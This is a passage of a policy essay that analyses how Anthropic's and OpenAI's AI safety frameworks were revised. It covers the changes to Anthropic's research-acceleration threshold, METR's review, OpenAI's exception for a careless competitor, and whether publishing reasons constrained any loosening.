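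Only version 3.3 gives a reason that is clearly boilerplate. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which would justify any change to any threshold in either direction. It did publish a marked-up copy showing what had changed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new threshold. A marked-up copy helps when the explanation is poor because readers can judge the change for themselves. Anthropic's log lists one for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the largest loosening. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be unreadable, but readers could follow a list of every old commitment and what became of it.

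A company can leave a loosening out of its own summaries of policy changes. Anthropic stated in the changelog for version 2.1 of its safety policy that it would no longer promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance. In its public log entry for the same version, it mentioned the new thresholds and a new commitment to reconsider them, but not the commitment it had dropped.

Both clarifications of the research threshold adopted the reading that is harder to meet. Version 3.1 specified that AI progress itself must double, which doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of self-reinforcing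 acceleration, which a level pace would not show. This reasoning is coherent, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but someone who reads only one clarification at a time would not notice that both resolved the ambiguity in the same direction.

### The threshold that Anthropic then met

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's position on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low at that time, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold.

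Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, writes that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed in July. With such a small margin, the exact definition could decide the answer, so a change described as a clarification deserves as much explanation as an openly announced one.

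On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had said earlier that it might do so imminently, so METR's review, published on 5 November, was probably not the only cause. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Readers did not get most of the evidence for the decision. The filing doesn't specify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR was not allowed to disclose some of the company's forecasts.

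Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it required safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to continue without them. Under version 3.4, if the threshold is met, Anthropic instead plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' alignment more systematically. None of these plans includes an automatic delay. There is no way to know whether the old policy would have forced a pause in November, because Anthropic had left the later safeguards largely undefined.

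Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead could still apply, but only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic expects that it will often not have enough information to know, and if it is unsure, it may go ahead.

### OpenAI's exception for a careless competitor

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by writing an exception into its policy. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

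OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if the company cannot tell what a competitor has done, because its clause requires evidence to loosen them. Anthropic's appendix instead requires evidence before its commitment to delay applies, so the commitment does not apply under the same uncertainty.

Outsiders could also check several of OpenAI's conditions, at least in part. They can see whether a competitor has released the system, and testers can compare how easily each model's safeguards fail. However, OpenAI judges the conditions itself, and the condition about overall risk is vague enough to interpret loosely. The clause also lets the least careful developer determine how much other companies with this clause may weaken their safeguards. If one company releases a model with very weak safeguards, the others could weaken theirs almost as much and still be more protective.

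An exception like this could also fall outside California's justification rule. If a company's framework under SB 53 already contains the clause, using it would not modify the framework, so the duty to publish a justification within 30 days would probably not apply. The public would then get only the acknowledgement that the clause requires. California could fix this by treating the first use of such an exception as a material modification.

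### What the published reasons changed

No public evidence shows that having to publish a reason prevented or delayed any loosening of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so readers had no chance to object first. If the prospect of criticism had stopped an earlier proposal, outsiders would not know, just as the antibiotic log had no entries for prescriptions doctors decided against. Anthropic's decision not to quietly water down its later safeguards may be an example of a proposal stopped this way, but the only evidence is Anthropic's own account.

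Five weeks after publishing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic released version 3.1, which revised two passages that readers had pointed out were unclear. One revision made explicit that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Anthropic said that neither revision significantly changed the substance, so the readers' feedback did not reduce the loosening.

The reasons were more useful for holding the company to its replacement commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of old goals, so anyone can compare them with the reported results, as Mozilla's readers did with Entrust's promises. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. Anthropic reports that it achieved this on 6 October,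 almost three months early.

Anthropic also says it will try not to make these goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This rule is better than a general duty to explain because it excludes the most tempting excuse. Version 3.0 might not have met it, since one reason for dropping the promise to pause was that some safeguards were too hard to achieve alone.

The most promising replacement is a justification that Anthropic must renew. If the company decides that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because competitors would do so anyway, its next Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how much the comparison mattered, and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This ties the reason to a particular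 decision and adds approvers besides the chief executive. The weakness is that Anthropic decides when these requirements apply.

Anthropic does not renew its reasons for version 3.0 itself in this way, although they depend on facts that can change. One reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, yet by November Amodei was proposing a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself. If a law like that bound Anthropic's competitors, pausing would no longer let them take the lead. Anthropic could state now which such changes would lead it to restore the promise, and say in every Risk Report whether they have happened.
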